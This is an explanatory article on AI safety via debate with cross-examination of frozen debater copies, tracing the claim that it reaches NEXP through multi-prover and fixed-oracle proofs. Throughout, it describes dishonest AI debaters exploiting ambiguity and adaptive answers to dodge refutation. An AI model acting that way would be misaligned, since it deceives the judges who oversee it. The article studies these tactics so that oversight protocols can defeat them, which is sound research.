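# Cross-examination of frozen AI copies as a fixed oracle, and the claim that it reaches NEXP

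## What is cross-examination of a frozen copy, and who said that it reaches NEXP?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for their supervisors. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge decides who has won. Cross-examination adds to this method by letting one debater question frozen copies of the other, which date from an earlier moment of the debate and have seen nothing since. In 2020 a group at OpenAI claimed that this addition makes debate much more powerful in theory, expanding the problems a weak judge can settle from a class called PSPACE to a larger class called NEXP.

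### Debate before a weak judge

The method comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. Two debaters see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making a limited number of short statements, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal rests on the hypothesis that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. Whether this holds for human judges is an empirical question that cannot be settled by proof, because nobody can define a human being mathematically.

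Irving and his co-authors therefore put an algorithm in the judge's place. It takes the text of the debate and returns one bit, true or false. Its only restriction is that it must run in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n (n² or n³, say, but not 2ⁿ). Complexity theorists usually use polynomial time to model computations that someone could actually carry out. The debaters have unlimited computing power. The vague question of how far a weak supervisor can oversee strong systems then becomes the precise question of which problems the judge H decides correctly when both debaters play as well as possible.

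Which problems H can settle depends on how many turns the debaters get. With no debaters, H must answer a question q alone. With one debater, H can check a solution x that the debater provides, so it can decide whether there exists an x with H(q, x) = 1. If an opponent then replies with y, the condition becomes "there exists an x such that for all y, H(q, x, y) = 1". Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the problems H can settle are those in PSPACE.

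Counting primes shows how this works. Suppose Alice claims to know exactly how many primes there are below 2ⁿ. The judge can test a single number for primality but cannot test all 2ⁿ. So Alice must also state how many primes lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points to that half. Alice splits it again, Bob points again, and after about n rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and test that one number for primality.

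Irving and colleagues describe such results only as analogies, and do not expect any trainable system to solve everything in PSPACE. They conclude from these results that, at least in principle, the supervisor's weakness need not be what limits the method.

### The classes, and what an oracle is

Five complexity classes matter here, each containing the one above it.

| Class | Which problems belong to it | Example |
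|---|---|---|
| P | An algorithm solves them in polynomial time | Is this number prime? |
| NP | Every yes-answer has a short proof, or witness, that a polynomial-time algorithm can check | Can this logical formula be made true? |
| PSPACE | An algorithm solves them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Are there more than k primes below this number? |
| EXP | An algorithm solves them within 2 to the power of some polynomial in n steps | Does this program stop within N steps, with N given in binary? |
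| NEXP | Every yes-answer has a witness, possibly exponentially long, that an exponential-time algorithm can check | Can this succinct formula be made true? |

A succinct formula is a huge logical formula described by a small circuit, which outputs any clause when given its number. A circuit that takes a 100-bit clause number can describe 2¹⁰⁰ clauses, which is more than 10³⁰. Nobody could write out that formula or, in general, an assignment of true and false to its variables. That assignment is the witness, and its size makes NEXP so much harder than NP.

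PSPACE lies inside NEXP. A machine with a polynomial amount of memory has only exponentially many possible states, so if it ever stops, it stops within exponential time. PSPACE therefore lies inside EXP, and EXP lies inside NEXP because a problem that a machine can solve outright needs no witness. Complexity theorists believe that NEXP is strictly larger than PSPACE, but nobody has proved it, although they have proved that P differs from EXP and that NP differs from NEXP. Going from PSPACE to NEXP is therefore a "boost" only if the two classes differ.

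An oracle is a black box that answers a question in one step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines it as a function from strings of some length l to a single bit. A function returns the same output for the same input, no matter who asks or in what order, so its complete list of answers (its answer table) exists before anyone asks the first question. An oracle of this kind is a fixed oracle. The paper also allows stochastic oracles, which draw a fresh random answer every time and so have no answer table.

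Debate theory uses oracles for two things. One is human judgement, which a judge can consult but nobody can write as code. The other is a frozen copy of a debater. The claim that cross-examination reaches NEXP depends on treating that copy as a fixed oracle.

### The ambiguity problem

Cross-examination began as a fix for a problem that came up in debate trials at OpenAI in late 2019, in which people played the debaters. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, found that dishonest debaters could escape refutation by making a claim with two possible meanings. When challenged, they would say they had meant whichever one suited them at that point.

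Their example is again a debate about primes. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute narrows to the claim that there are five primes up to 10 (there are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7), and then to the claim that two of the five lie "between 5 and 10". That leaves three primes up to 5, which is correct.

The argument is flawed whether or not "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If it does, two primes qualify, 5 and 7, so the claim is true, but the total of five no longer follows because 5 has been counted in both halves. If it does not, the halves do not overlap, but only 7 qualifies, so the claim is false. However, a debater who has not settled on a reading can wait to see which part is attacked and then choose the reading that makes that part sound.

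In a case this small, the honest debater can ask in front of the judge which meaning is intended. Ambiguity becomes a problem when resolving it would take more text than the judge can read, and the OpenAI rules allowed a debater 250 characters for an entire argument.

Barnes and colleagues also give a version for machines, in which a computation runs for 2ⁿ steps and its memory is larger than the whole transcript of the debate. The dishonest debater claims a false final state. If the memory were small, the debater would state its contents at the midpoint and the opponent would attack whichever half contained the error, as in the halving game for primes. Here the contents do not fit in the transcript, so the debater can only describe them loosely.

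In the first round, the honest debater can find the half that contains the error with one question. One possible midpoint follows from the true start and a different one leads to the false end, so the debater asks for a bit on which they differ. In the next round, the ends of the disputed segment may be ambiguous too. Exponentially many possible midpoints may then be consistent with one end, and exponentially many with the other, even if none is consistent with both. In that case, no polynomial number of questions will reliably find the half that contains the error.

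Debate without cross-examination cannot go beyond PSPACE, because a backtracking search through all possible transcripts can determine who wins using only about as much memory as one transcript takes up. A problem whose working does not fit in the transcript may lie beyond that limit, and debaters who meet one find that they can no longer hold each other to definite answers.

### Freeze, question, quote

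Under the OpenAI rules, a debater who wants to cross-examine first picks a claim, an objection or an earlier cross-examination answer from the debate. The questions then go to a copy of the debater who wrote that text, frozen immediately after writing it. The copy has all the information the debater had at that moment and none from later.

The copy is then asked a question of at most 200 characters and answers within the same limit. This exchange is separate from the main debate, so the copy does not see how the argument continued or what other copies are being asked. In the prime example, it cannot tell whether the count or the addition will be challenged, so it cannot choose the convenient meaning. In the writeup's version, it answers that "between 5 and 10" means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater then disputes the count, since only 7 qualifies. If the copy had included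 5, the honest debater would have disputed the addition.

Finally, the questioner can quote the exchange to the judge. The question and answer go into the transcript in place of an argument, with a note of who was examined. The judge spends no time on exchanges that nobody quotes, which matters because the honest debater may need many questions to find the weak spot but only one or two to demonstrate it.

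The rules let a debater ask the same question several times, ten for example, and choose which answer to show. This fits poorly with the theory, because a fixed oracle would give the same answer every time, and repeating a question makes sense only if answers can vary.

The mechanism leaves a dishonest debater with two options. If its copies answer consistently, it has in effect committed to the whole argument in advance, and the honest debater can go straight to the flaw. If they answer inconsistently, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. Barnes and colleagues were hopeful about this but thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still break the mechanism.

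Beth Barnes returned to the idea in an interview with Filan (2021) and said it was one of the things that made the debate mechanism look much more promising to her. She noted that researchers can do this with a machine learning system but not with a person. They can save a copy of the debater from an earlier stage and question it without the later context, which forces the debater to stay consistent.

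The formal definition is broader than the OpenAI rules. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition of debate with cross-examination, both debaters and the judge can query independent, non-communicating copies of both debaters, and the judge may read only selected parts of the transcript. The judge can therefore question copies directly, without waiting for a debater to quote them. The definition does not specify when a copy is taken, which was central to the original rules. For language models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest running several copies of one model or, more efficiently, querying the same model with the earlier messages of the debate removed from its context.

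*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) later used "cross-examination" in a second sense, for a protocol in which one debater writes out a whole computation and the other points to a single wrong step, which the judge checks. This protocol involves no copies. The written computation has polynomial length and both sides can see it, so the protocol has the same power as ordinary debate. The paper's main theorem is that a judge who reads only about log n bits can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with the help of a short fixed hint for each input length. The theorem concerns how little the judge has to read and has no bearing on the NEXP claim.

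### The history of the claim

The NEXP claim first appeared almost in passing, in a writeup that the OpenAI team published early in 2020 about work it did in the second half of 2019. The team remarks that, in "theory-land", cross-examination "gives debate a boost from PSPACE to NEXP", and links to a separate proof.

The writeup spells out only a narrower argument, about the computation with the oversized memory. The argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that, for every bit of every intermediate state, a copy of the dishonest debater from the start of the game would give one particular answer more than half the time. The second is that the honest debater knows those answers. The honest debater can then play as if the opponent had written out the entire computation, halving it repeatedly until one wrong step remains and then questioning fresh copies about the few bits involved. This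 handles a deterministic computation, which is an EXP problem. For NEXP, the debater must also commit to an exponentially long witness, and the writeup leaves that to the linked proof.

In July 2020, Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* sorted proposals for training safe AI by the largest complexity class each had been shown to reach, assuming that the human is a polynomial-time algorithm and the trained model is optimal. It listed debate with cross-examination at NEXP, linking to an existing proof without giving a new argument. Hubinger warned that his list contained "only lower bounds rather than upper bounds", so a proposal might be stronger than its entry suggested. Six days later, in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, he used a better argument to move three other proposals from PSPACE to EXP. The updated list kept debate with cross-examination at NEXP.

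A reader of the first list had a different doubt, about whether to take the complexity classes literally. People can solve a satisfiability puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, even though satisfiability is among the hardest problems in NP, but they can't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though that problem is in P. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with size, whereas a human judge has a fixed and fairly small amount of time and attention. The objection is fair, and it applies as much to the PSPACE result for ordinary debate as to the NEXP claim.

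Three years later, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that cross-examination "extends the power of debate to all of NEXP". They credited Barnes and Christiano and gave no proof, since they were interested in debates that an honest debater can win without enormous computing power. They do prove a theorem about cross-examination that comes close to the claim. For any computation of T steps, the judge needs time proportional to l log T, where l is the length of a question to the human, and only a constant number of such questions. The theorem does not require T to be polynomial. If T is exponential, log T is still polynomial, so a polynomial-time judge could check an exponential-time computation, which would cover EXP. However, the debaters would then have to work for exponential time, which the paper sets out to avoid, and going from EXP to NEXP would still require a witness.

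By 2025 the claim was also being stated as an equality: cross-examination = NEXP. Hubinger listed lower bounds, which support only the claim that such debates can settle every problem in NEXP. The equality also requires that they settle no problem outside NEXP. For ordinary debate, the corresponding upper bound is easy to prove with the backtracking search. That search does not carry over directly to cross-examination, because it would have to range over the debaters' answer tables, which are exponentially long.

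UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, still lists cross-examination among the alternative debate protocols in its Alignment Project, a funding programme for alignment research. Searches did not find the separate proof that the writeup links to, and neither Hubinger nor Brown-Cohen and his co-authors reproduce it. The closest published result is a theorem by Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, which predates AI debate. It concerns a single prover, complexity theory's word for a debater, that has to act as a fixed oracle.

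## What does a prover lose when all its answers are fixed in advance?

A prover whose answers are fixed in advance can no longer adapt each answer to the questions it has already heard. An honest prover loses nothing, because a true answer stays true whatever else the judge has asked. But a dishonest prover now needs a complete set of answers that are consistent with each other, which it may not have needed before, and such a set may not exist.

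### Four vertices and three colours

Suppose a prover claims that four vertices, each joined to all the others by an edge, can be coloured with three colours so that no edge has the same colour at both ends. The claim is false because two of the vertices must share a colour, and those two are joined.

The judge tests the claim by picking one of the six edges at random and asking for the colours of its two ends. Suppose first that the prover has to fix a colouring beforehand. The best it can do is use one colour twice and the other two once each, which leaves one edge whose ends match. The judge catches the prover with probability at least 1/6. Because the colouring stays the same, the judge can repeat the test, and the prover's chance of passing every time falls below 1% after 26 random picks.

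If the prover hears both questions in one conversation, it can call the first vertex red and the second blue, whichever vertices they are, and pass every time. No colouring of the four vertices would produce all these answers, but the judge sees only two of them in any one test.

In a graph this small, the judge could ask for all four colours at once and see the clash. It can't do that when the graph has 2¹⁰⁰ vertices and it can ask about only a few hundred. A prover that hears the whole conversation then only has to find acceptable colours for those few hundred vertices. A fixed table has to cover all 2¹⁰⁰, so if the claim is false, the table must contain a bad edge. Random tests would almost never hit a single bad edge among so many, so the judge still needs some way of finding it.

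In *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Babai, Fortnow and Lund make the same distinction between a fixed oracle and an adaptive prover, whose later answers can depend on earlier questions. They call the difference "seemingly slight" and say it accounts for the increase in power from PSPACE to NEXP.

### One table and many provers

The theorem behind the NEXP claim connects fixed tables with an older idea, questioning several provers who cannot talk to each other. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues introduced this idea for use in cryptography in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (1988). They compared the provers to two suspects who agree on an alibi before the police question them in separate rooms. The suspects can plan as much as they like beforehand, but once the questioning starts, neither knows what the other has been asked.

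Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, proved that a judge can settle exactly the same problems with a fixed oracle as with separate provers. Their "probabilistic oracle machine" is a polynomial-time judge that tosses coins and puts questions to a fixed oracle. For such a machine to settle a problem, two conditions must hold for inputs of length n:

- If the true answer is yes, there is some answer table that makes the judge accept with probability above 1 − 1/2ⁿ (completeness).
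- If the true answer is no, every answer table makes the judge accept with probability below 1/2ⁿ (soundness).

A multi-prover protocol must meet the same two conditions, with "some provers" and "all provers" in place of "some table" and "every table". The number of provers can grow polynomially with n. A single edge test on the four vertices would not meet the second condition, because a bad colouring passes five times out of six, but enough repetitions reduce the error to the level the definition requires.

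The first half of the proof replaces the separate provers with an oracle, which is a fixed table of answers. To get prover 2's third reply, for example, the judge asks the oracle a question containing the input, the prover number 2, the round number 3, and the three messages it has sent to prover 2 so far. The table has one entry for each such combination. The question leaves out messages to the other provers, so the answer cannot depend on them, just as prover 2 could not have overheard them.

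A table of honest provers' answers can therefore convince the judge as often as the provers do. If some table fooled the judge into accepting a false claim, the provers could agree in advance to answer from it and would fool the original judge too. The original protocol is sound, so no such table exists.

The same encoding works for a single adaptive prover. A fixed table can do everything an adaptive prover can do, as long as the judge includes the earlier messages in each new question. Fixing the answers therefore lets the judge decide how much of the conversation each answer can depend on, whereas an adaptive prover's answers can always depend on all of it.

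The equivalence covers which claims provers can prove, but it does not extend to secrecy. Ben-Or and colleagues wanted proofs that reveal nothing beyond the truth of the claim. A prover without memory is a poor substitute here because it cannot check that the history in the judge's question is genuine. A judge could invent a history to get an answer it would never have received in the real conversation.

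### Forty thousand provers

The second half of the proof goes in the other direction, replacing a table with separate provers. This is harder because separate provers may use different tables. In the four-vertex example, the judge might send one end of the edge to each of two provers. If the first prover calls every vertex red and the second calls every vertex blue, they pass every test. Each prover's answers are fixed in advance, but they come from two different tables.

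Fortnow and colleagues deal with this by putting each question to many provers. Suppose the oracle machine runs for nᵏ steps, so it can ask at most nᵏ questions. The new judge puts 4nᵏ⁺¹ provers in a random order and runs the oracle machine. Whenever the machine asks a question, the judge puts it to the next n provers in the order. If all n give the same answer, the judge uses it. If they disagree, the judge rejects at once. Each prover receives at most one question, so its answer can't depend on earlier questions.

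Honest provers all answer from the same table, so they never disagree and do as well as the oracle. The majority answers of dishonest provers also form a table, which holds the answer that most of the 4nᵏ⁺¹ provers would give to each possible question. Dishonest provers can get a false claim accepted in two ways.

1. Every answer the judge uses matches the majority table. The judge is then in effect questioning a fixed oracle, and no fixed oracle makes it accept a false claim with probability above 1/2ⁿ.
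2. At some point, all n provers in a group give the minority answer. At most 2nᵏ⁺¹ provers, half of the total, can hold a minority view on any question. The judge uses up at most nᵏ⁺¹ provers in the whole run, so at least 3nᵏ⁺¹ are still available when it draws a group. Each member of the group thus has a chance of at most 2/3 of being in the minority, and all n are with probability at most (2/3)ⁿ.

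There are at most nᵏ groups, so the second way succeeds with probability at most nᵏ(2/3)ⁿ. Adding the probability of the first way gives a total below (nᵏ + 1)(2/3)ⁿ.

For n = 100 and k = 1, the judge asks at most 100 questions and needs 40,000 provers, but uses at most 10,000 of them. The bound is 101 × (2/3)¹⁰⁰, or about 2.5 in 10¹⁶.

Fortnow's *Complexity-Theoretic Aspects of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989) credits an earlier version of the proof to Rompel's write-up. This version needs only the 10,000 provers that the judge might use. It starts from the questions the machine would ask if all the answers came from the majority table. Each group is then a random sample of all the provers, not just those left over, and at most half of all provers can be in the minority. This gives a bound of (nᵏ + 1)/2ⁿ, or about 8 in 10²⁹ for the same numbers. Either bound is enough for the theorem, since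 both shrink exponentially.

### Two provers are enough

Ben-Or and colleagues had already shown that two provers can replace any number k of provers. The judge sends all its coin tosses to the first prover, which returns the complete conversations that the judge would have had with each of the k original provers. The judge then picks one of the k at random and actually holds that conversation with the second prover. If the first prover has misreported any of the conversations, the judge detects this with probability at least 1/k.

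Babai and colleagues use a shorter form of this check to replace an oracle. The judge asks the first prover all its questions, then picks one at random and asks the second prover the same question. The judge rejects if the two answers differ.

The second prover hears only one question per run, so its possible answers for that run form a fixed table. The first prover hears every question and can adapt its answers, but it risks being contradicted whenever an answer differs from that table. If its answers always match the table, the judge receives the answers a fixed oracle would give, and a false claim has almost no chance of being accepted. If even one of 100 answers differs, the judge has at least a 1/100 chance of repeating that question to the second prover and exposing the contradiction.

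A chance of 1/100 is small, so the judge repeats the whole procedure. The provers' chance of deviating undetected in every run is at most 0.99 to the power of the number of runs, which falls below 1% after 459 runs. For n = 100, the proof by Babai and colleagues uses 10,000 runs, which makes the chance less than e⁻¹⁰⁰. The provers may talk to each other between runs and agree on a new table each time, but the same odds apply to every table they choose.

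On the four vertices, the judge could toss a coin before each run. On heads, it picks a random edge and sends one end to each prover, expecting different colours. On tails, it sends the same random vertex to both, expecting the same colour. Either way, each prover receives one random vertex and cannot tell which test it is in. The red and blue provers now fail half the time. If the two tables differ on at least one vertex, the same-colour test catches them with probability at least 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. If the tables are identical, the different-colour test catches them with probability at least 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12. The provers therefore cheat best by agreeing on a single table with one bad edge, which makes them behave like one fixed oracle.

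The runs have to come one after another. Fortnow and colleagues published results in 1988 that relied on the mistaken belief that a judge could save time by sending the questions for several runs together. They later found the mistake and gave a small game as a counterexample. The judge sends a random bit a to one prover and a random bit b to the other, and the provers reply with bits c and d. They win if exactly one of the two statements "a or c is 1" and "b or d is 1" is true. The best strategy wins half the time, so the provers should win two independent rounds a quarter of the time. But if each prover receives its bits for both rounds together, the provers can win both with probability 3/8. Each prover replies 0 and 0 if both its bits are 0, and otherwise replies 1 and 1. They then win both rounds when exactly one of them has received two zeros, and lose both otherwise.

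Each prover here sees two of its own questions together, so it can choose the two answers jointly, even though it learns nothing about the other prover's questions. A fixed table with a separate entry for each question cannot do this, so a judge with a fixed oracle can ask all its questions at once.

A judge can also make a single prover fix its answers by having it commit to them at the start. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, needed this for an AI safety protocol with one prover and no opponent. The prover has carried out a long computation that consults an oracle, such as human judgement, many times. The judge wants to check only a few of those consultations, so the prover reveals entries from its list of them on request. When later consultations depend on earlier answers, many slightly different lists may pass the checks, and the prover can choose among them after hearing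 which entries the judge wants. The protocol therefore fails unless the prover sends checksums of the list at the start and proves that everything it reveals later matches them. An oracle doesn't need this step, because its answers are fixed by definition. Even with the checksums, the protocol covers only computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the answers are wrong.

### Identical copies

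A frozen copy also comes close to having that property by definition. Let s be the debater's saved state, including everything it had read when someone copied it, and let q be the question. If the program involves no randomness, its answer is some function f(s, q). Every copy starts from the same s, so the answer varies only with q. The list of values f(s, q) for all possible q is an answer table. Freezing s fixes every entry in this table, even if nobody writes it down and the debater has never thought about most of the entries.

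Every copy gives a vertex the same colour unless something tells the copies apart, such as a serial number, a clock, or information about what another copy was asked. If nothing does, the judge can send the two ends of an edge to two different copies and catch a false colouring with probability at least 1/6, twice the 1/12 for two separate provers under the coin-toss test. The judge doesn't need a majority of 40,000 or a second prover to repeat questions to.

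Even with fixed answers, a prover can give the same vertex two colours if the wording of the questions varies. Suppose the judge asks one copy for the colour of "the first end of the edge, vertex A" and another for the colour of "the second end, vertex B". A table can then hold "red" for every question about a first end and "blue" for every question about a second end. It is still a single fixed table, but it has two entries for each vertex. The first half of the theorem relies on the same effect, since one oracle can play many provers only if each question includes the prover's number. A judge who wants one colour per vertex must therefore ask about that vertex in exactly the same words every time, whatever the answer is for.

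The copies would also stop acting as a single fixed oracle if they sampled their answers at random, because s and q would no longer determine the answer. Giving the copies different contexts would have the same effect, because they would no longer share s.

The judge cannot tell from the answers alone whether they were fixed in advance. Czerner, Krauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* that a judge cannot check whether a prover has no memory or whether two provers are independent. Their protocol lets a weak computer check a proof that a logical formula cannot be made true, even when the proof is exponentially longer than the formula. It uses two provers, one of which must act as an oracle, or "memoryless" prover. If the judge can trust a prover to act as an oracle of a particular algebraic form, one prover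 is enough, and its work shrinks by a factor of n, the number of variables in the formula. Czerner and colleagues conclude that such protocols offer "safety" but are unsuitable where "security" is needed.

When separate provers run on someone else's machines, the judge has to trust that they are isolated, which is a serious limitation. This is less of a problem with frozen copies, because the people supervising a debate would normally run the copies themselves. They can start each copy from the same file, ask it one question and shut it down. The isolation then depends on how well the supervisors control their own computers, not on the debater's honesty.

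### Why a fixed table cannot take the judge beyond NEXP

Fortnow and colleagues also proved that a judge questioning a fixed oracle can settle only problems in NEXP. Their proof uses the oracle's full table of answers as the witness.

Suppose the judge runs for at most T steps, where T is a polynomial in n. It can then write questions of at most T bits and toss at most T coins, so there are 2ᵀ⁺¹ − 1 possible questions and 2ᵀ possible sequences of coin tosses. For T = 10, that makes 2,047 questions and 1,024 sequences. For T = 100, a table with one fixed answer per question has about 2.5 × 10³⁰ entries, but this is still only exponential in T. *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011) describes the table as a single string of exponential length that encodes all the questions and answers.

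A nondeterministic machine, which may guess a witness before checking it, can now settle the problem as follows:

1. Guess an answer for every one of the 2ᵀ⁺¹ − 1 questions.
2. Run the judge once for each of the 2ᵀ coin sequences, looking up its questions in the guessed table.
3. Count the runs in which the judge accepts, and answer yes if they make up more than half.

If the true answer is yes, some table makes the judge accept in at least a 1 − 1/2ⁿ share of the runs, and the machine can guess that table. If the true answer is no, the share is at most 1/2ⁿ for every table, so no guess raises it above one half. The machine makes 2ᵀ runs of at most T steps each, plus the time to look up answers, so it finishes in exponential time and the problem is in NEXP.

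A single adaptive prover is easier to simulate than a fixed table. The backtracking search that keeps ordinary debate within PSPACE works here too, with an average over the judge's coin tosses in place of the opponent's best reply. The search fails for a fixed table because the same question can come up in many branches and must get the same answer in each. In the four-vertex example, it would choose two different colours for each edge separately and calculate that the prover can always pass, but a prover with a fixed table passes at most five times in six. Babai and colleagues note that the PSPACE argument does not carry over to several provers. Their theorem also rules out any upper limit smaller than NEXP, because it shows that separate provers, and so fixed tables, can settle every problem in NEXP.

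The limit applies to what a judge can verify, and we can infer little from it about how hard the answers are to produce. A machine that guesses a good table may find a different one each time, whereas provers in separate rooms must all use the same one. They could agree on the first good table in alphabetical order, but Fortnow and colleagues point out that, as far as anyone knows, finding it would take more than nondeterministic exponential time. The limit also assumes that the judge questions one table with no opponent present. Adding an opponent who chooses questions, or a second debater with its own table, would require a separate argument.

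### Ordinary programs as fixed oracles

Computer scientists were making the same assumption about ordinary software when these theorems appeared. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan wanted users to be able to check a program's output on a particular input without proving the whole program correct. Their "instance checker" is a fast randomised algorithm that receives an input x and can run the program on any inputs. With high probability, it should approve the program if the program is right on all inputs, and report a fault if the program is wrong on x. *Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many* (2015) says that the oracle in this setting "models a possibly buggy program".

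Blum and Kannan defined a restricted kind of oracle proof in which the honest oracle may answer only questions about the problem, while a dishonest one may compute anything. They showed that a problem has an instance checker if both its yes-answers and its no-answers have such proofs. Fortnow and colleagues showed that these proofs exist exactly when there is a multi-prover protocol whose honest provers need only answer questions about the problem. A correct program can then act as the honest prover without any extra abilities.

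Memory would spoil this kind of check just as it did for the colouring. Take a program that should multiply its input by 7 and return the remainder after division by 101. One test runs the program on two random numbers and on their sum, then checks whether the first two outputs add up to the third, again taking remainders. For 20 and 30, the correct outputs are 39 and 8, and for 50 it is 47. A program that always gives the same output for the same input can pass this test on nearly all pairs only if it multiplies nearly all inputs by some fixed number. A few more questions can establish whether that number is 7. But a program that stores earlier calls could return 1 for 20, 1 for 30 and then 2 for 50, and could pass every such test this way without multiplying anything.

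*Program Result Checking against Adaptive Programs and in Cryptographic Settings* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1989) treats adaptive programs as a separate case. For a program that uses no randomness, the simplest precaution is to restart it from the same saved state before every call, so that earlier calls cannot affect its answers.

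## How does questioning a frozen copy settle a NEXP problem?

A judge can settle a NEXP problem by letting one debater point to a flaw in the other's answer table, then asking frozen copies for the few entries involved. The table is exponentially long, but a false claim always leaves an error in some part small enough for the judge to check. The protocol below does this for succinct formulas, but it is a reconstruction and may differ from the missing proof that Barnes and colleagues link to.

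### One clause, three questions

The formula is a long list of clauses. Each clause names three variables and a value for each, as in "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". A clause is true if at least one of its variables has the named value. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of values makes every clause true.

1. One debater, the claimant, asserts that the formula is satisfiable. The people running the debate save its state at that moment.
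2. The other debater, the critic, gives the number of one clause.
3. The judge runs the circuit on that number to get the clause.
4. The judge starts three copies from the saved state and asks each for the value of one of the clause's variables. The question contains the variable's number and nothing else. Any answer other than "true" counts as "false".
5. If the three answers make the clause true, the claimant wins. If they don't, the critic wins.

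If the formula is satisfiable, an honest claimant's copies all answer from the same satisfying assignment. There may be many, so the copies need a fixed rule for picking one, such as taking the first in alphabetical order. Every clause is true under that assignment, so the claimant wins whichever clause the critic names.

If the formula is not satisfiable, the copies still give every variable one fixed value, so their answer table is an assignment that makes at least one clause false. A critic who knows the table points to one such clause. The copies then return the three values that make it false, and the critic wins.

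Neither half of the proof involves chance. The judge tosses no coins, and the debater who is right can always win.

A false claim that a formula can be satisfied can always be exposed, because every assignment makes at least one clause false. For example, a formula might contain all eight clauses that can be made from three variables. Each assignment makes exactly one of them false, so the claimant can only choose which one. If x is true, y is false and z is true, the false clause is "x is false, or y is true, or z is false".

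For a formula with 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) variables and 2⁴³ (about 8.8 trillion) clauses, an assignment would fill 137 gigabytes. The critic sends a 43-bit clause number, from which the circuit produces three 40-bit variable numbers and three bits for the values specified in the clause. The judge sends one variable number to each of three copies and reads three bits of the assignment. If only one clause were false, a judge who picked a clause at random would have one chance in 8.8 trillion of finding it.

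An ordinary computer could check a 137-gigabyte assignment clause by clause, given enough hours. With 2⁴⁰⁰ variables, nobody could store the assignment, but the judge would still read only three bits of it, and each question would grow to just 400 bits.

The clause protocol prevents evasion by recording any unclear answer in the table as "false". Evasion is harder to deal with in ordinary language. Barnes and colleagues describe a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The honest debater asks a copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. If it covers only the ice, it can increase without the total displacement increasing, so the tub need not overflow. If it includes the air, the claim that the iceberg sinks lower is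 wrong, because the air escapes instead of sinking. But if the copy refuses to choose, the honest debater can only rephrase the question and show the judge the refusal.

### From formulas to every NEXP problem

A judge who can settle succinct formulas can settle every problem in NEXP, because a polynomial-time algorithm can translate any such problem into a succinct formula.

When a machine checks an exponentially long witness in exponential time, its run can be written as a grid with one row for each time step and one column for each memory cell. Each entry records the cell's contents, whether the machine is working at that cell and, if so, its internal state. An entry depends only on the three nearest entries in the row above, so a few clauses can express the rule for each entry, with extra variables to limit each clause to three literals. Other clauses fix the input in the first row and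 require the machine to accept by the last. The witness is also in the first row, but no clause fixes its value. An assignment that satisfies every clause therefore gives a complete record of the machine accepting some witness.

Because the same rule applies everywhere in the grid, a small circuit can work out the row and column from a clause number and output the clause without the whole grid being written out.

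The closest published protocol is Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 protocol for a computation of T steps. One debater outputs a record of the whole computation. The other names a step and the earlier entries it depends on, and the judge checks that step. A correct record passes whichever step the opponent names, while an incorrect one must contain a step that does not follow. In another version, the debater first outputs a witness, which the paper assumes has polynomial length. If the judge could look up single bits of the witness, the argument would also work for an exponentially long one and so cover NEXP.

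Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the same kind of check to a written-out circuit in their 2026 work on judges who read very little. The judge reads the number of one disputed gate, its claimed output and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, this takes log₂ s + 3 bits, or 43 bits for 2⁴⁰ gates.

The paper's main theorem limits the judge to reading about log n bits, which rules out using an exponentially long record. The decision of a judge who reads ℓ bits can depend on at most 2^ℓ places in the input and transcript, which is only polynomially many when ℓ is about log n. In the clause protocol, the critic's message can be polynomially long, so the critic can single out one of exponentially many clauses. Frozen copies then supply the relevant entries of a table without anyone having written it down.

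### The 2020 argument about a long computation

Barnes and colleagues print one argument in full. In it, a dishonest debater makes a false claim about the final state of a 2ⁿ-step computation, whose states are too long for the judge to read. Each state is a row in the grid.

The writeup assumes that, for each bit, copies frozen at the start give one value more than half the time, and that the honest debater knows these values. The values fill in a whole grid, so the honest debater can play as if its opponent had written out the grid.

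If the first row of this grid contradicts the input, or the last row contradicts the claimed result, the honest debater can expose the mismatch by asking about one bit. Otherwise the grid begins correctly and ends incorrectly, so some row does not follow from the one before it. The debaters halve the disputed stretch in each round, with the honest debater challenging the half that contains the faulty step. For 2ⁿ steps, n rounds are enough to isolate the faulty one, so 2⁴⁰ steps take 40 rounds.

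Suppose the machine should leave a certain cell unchanged in this step, but the dishonest debater's grid has a 0 there before the step and a 1 after it. If the debater admits to both values, the judge can see that the step breaks the machine's rule. The debater may instead claim that the cell held a 1 all along, which makes the step look correct. The honest debater then asks copies of the dishonest debater from the start of the game for the earlier value. These copies don't know where the dispute has ended up, so each answers 0 with probability above one half. The chance that ten copies all fail to answer 0 is below one in a thousand, and a single 0 contradicts the debater's new claim.

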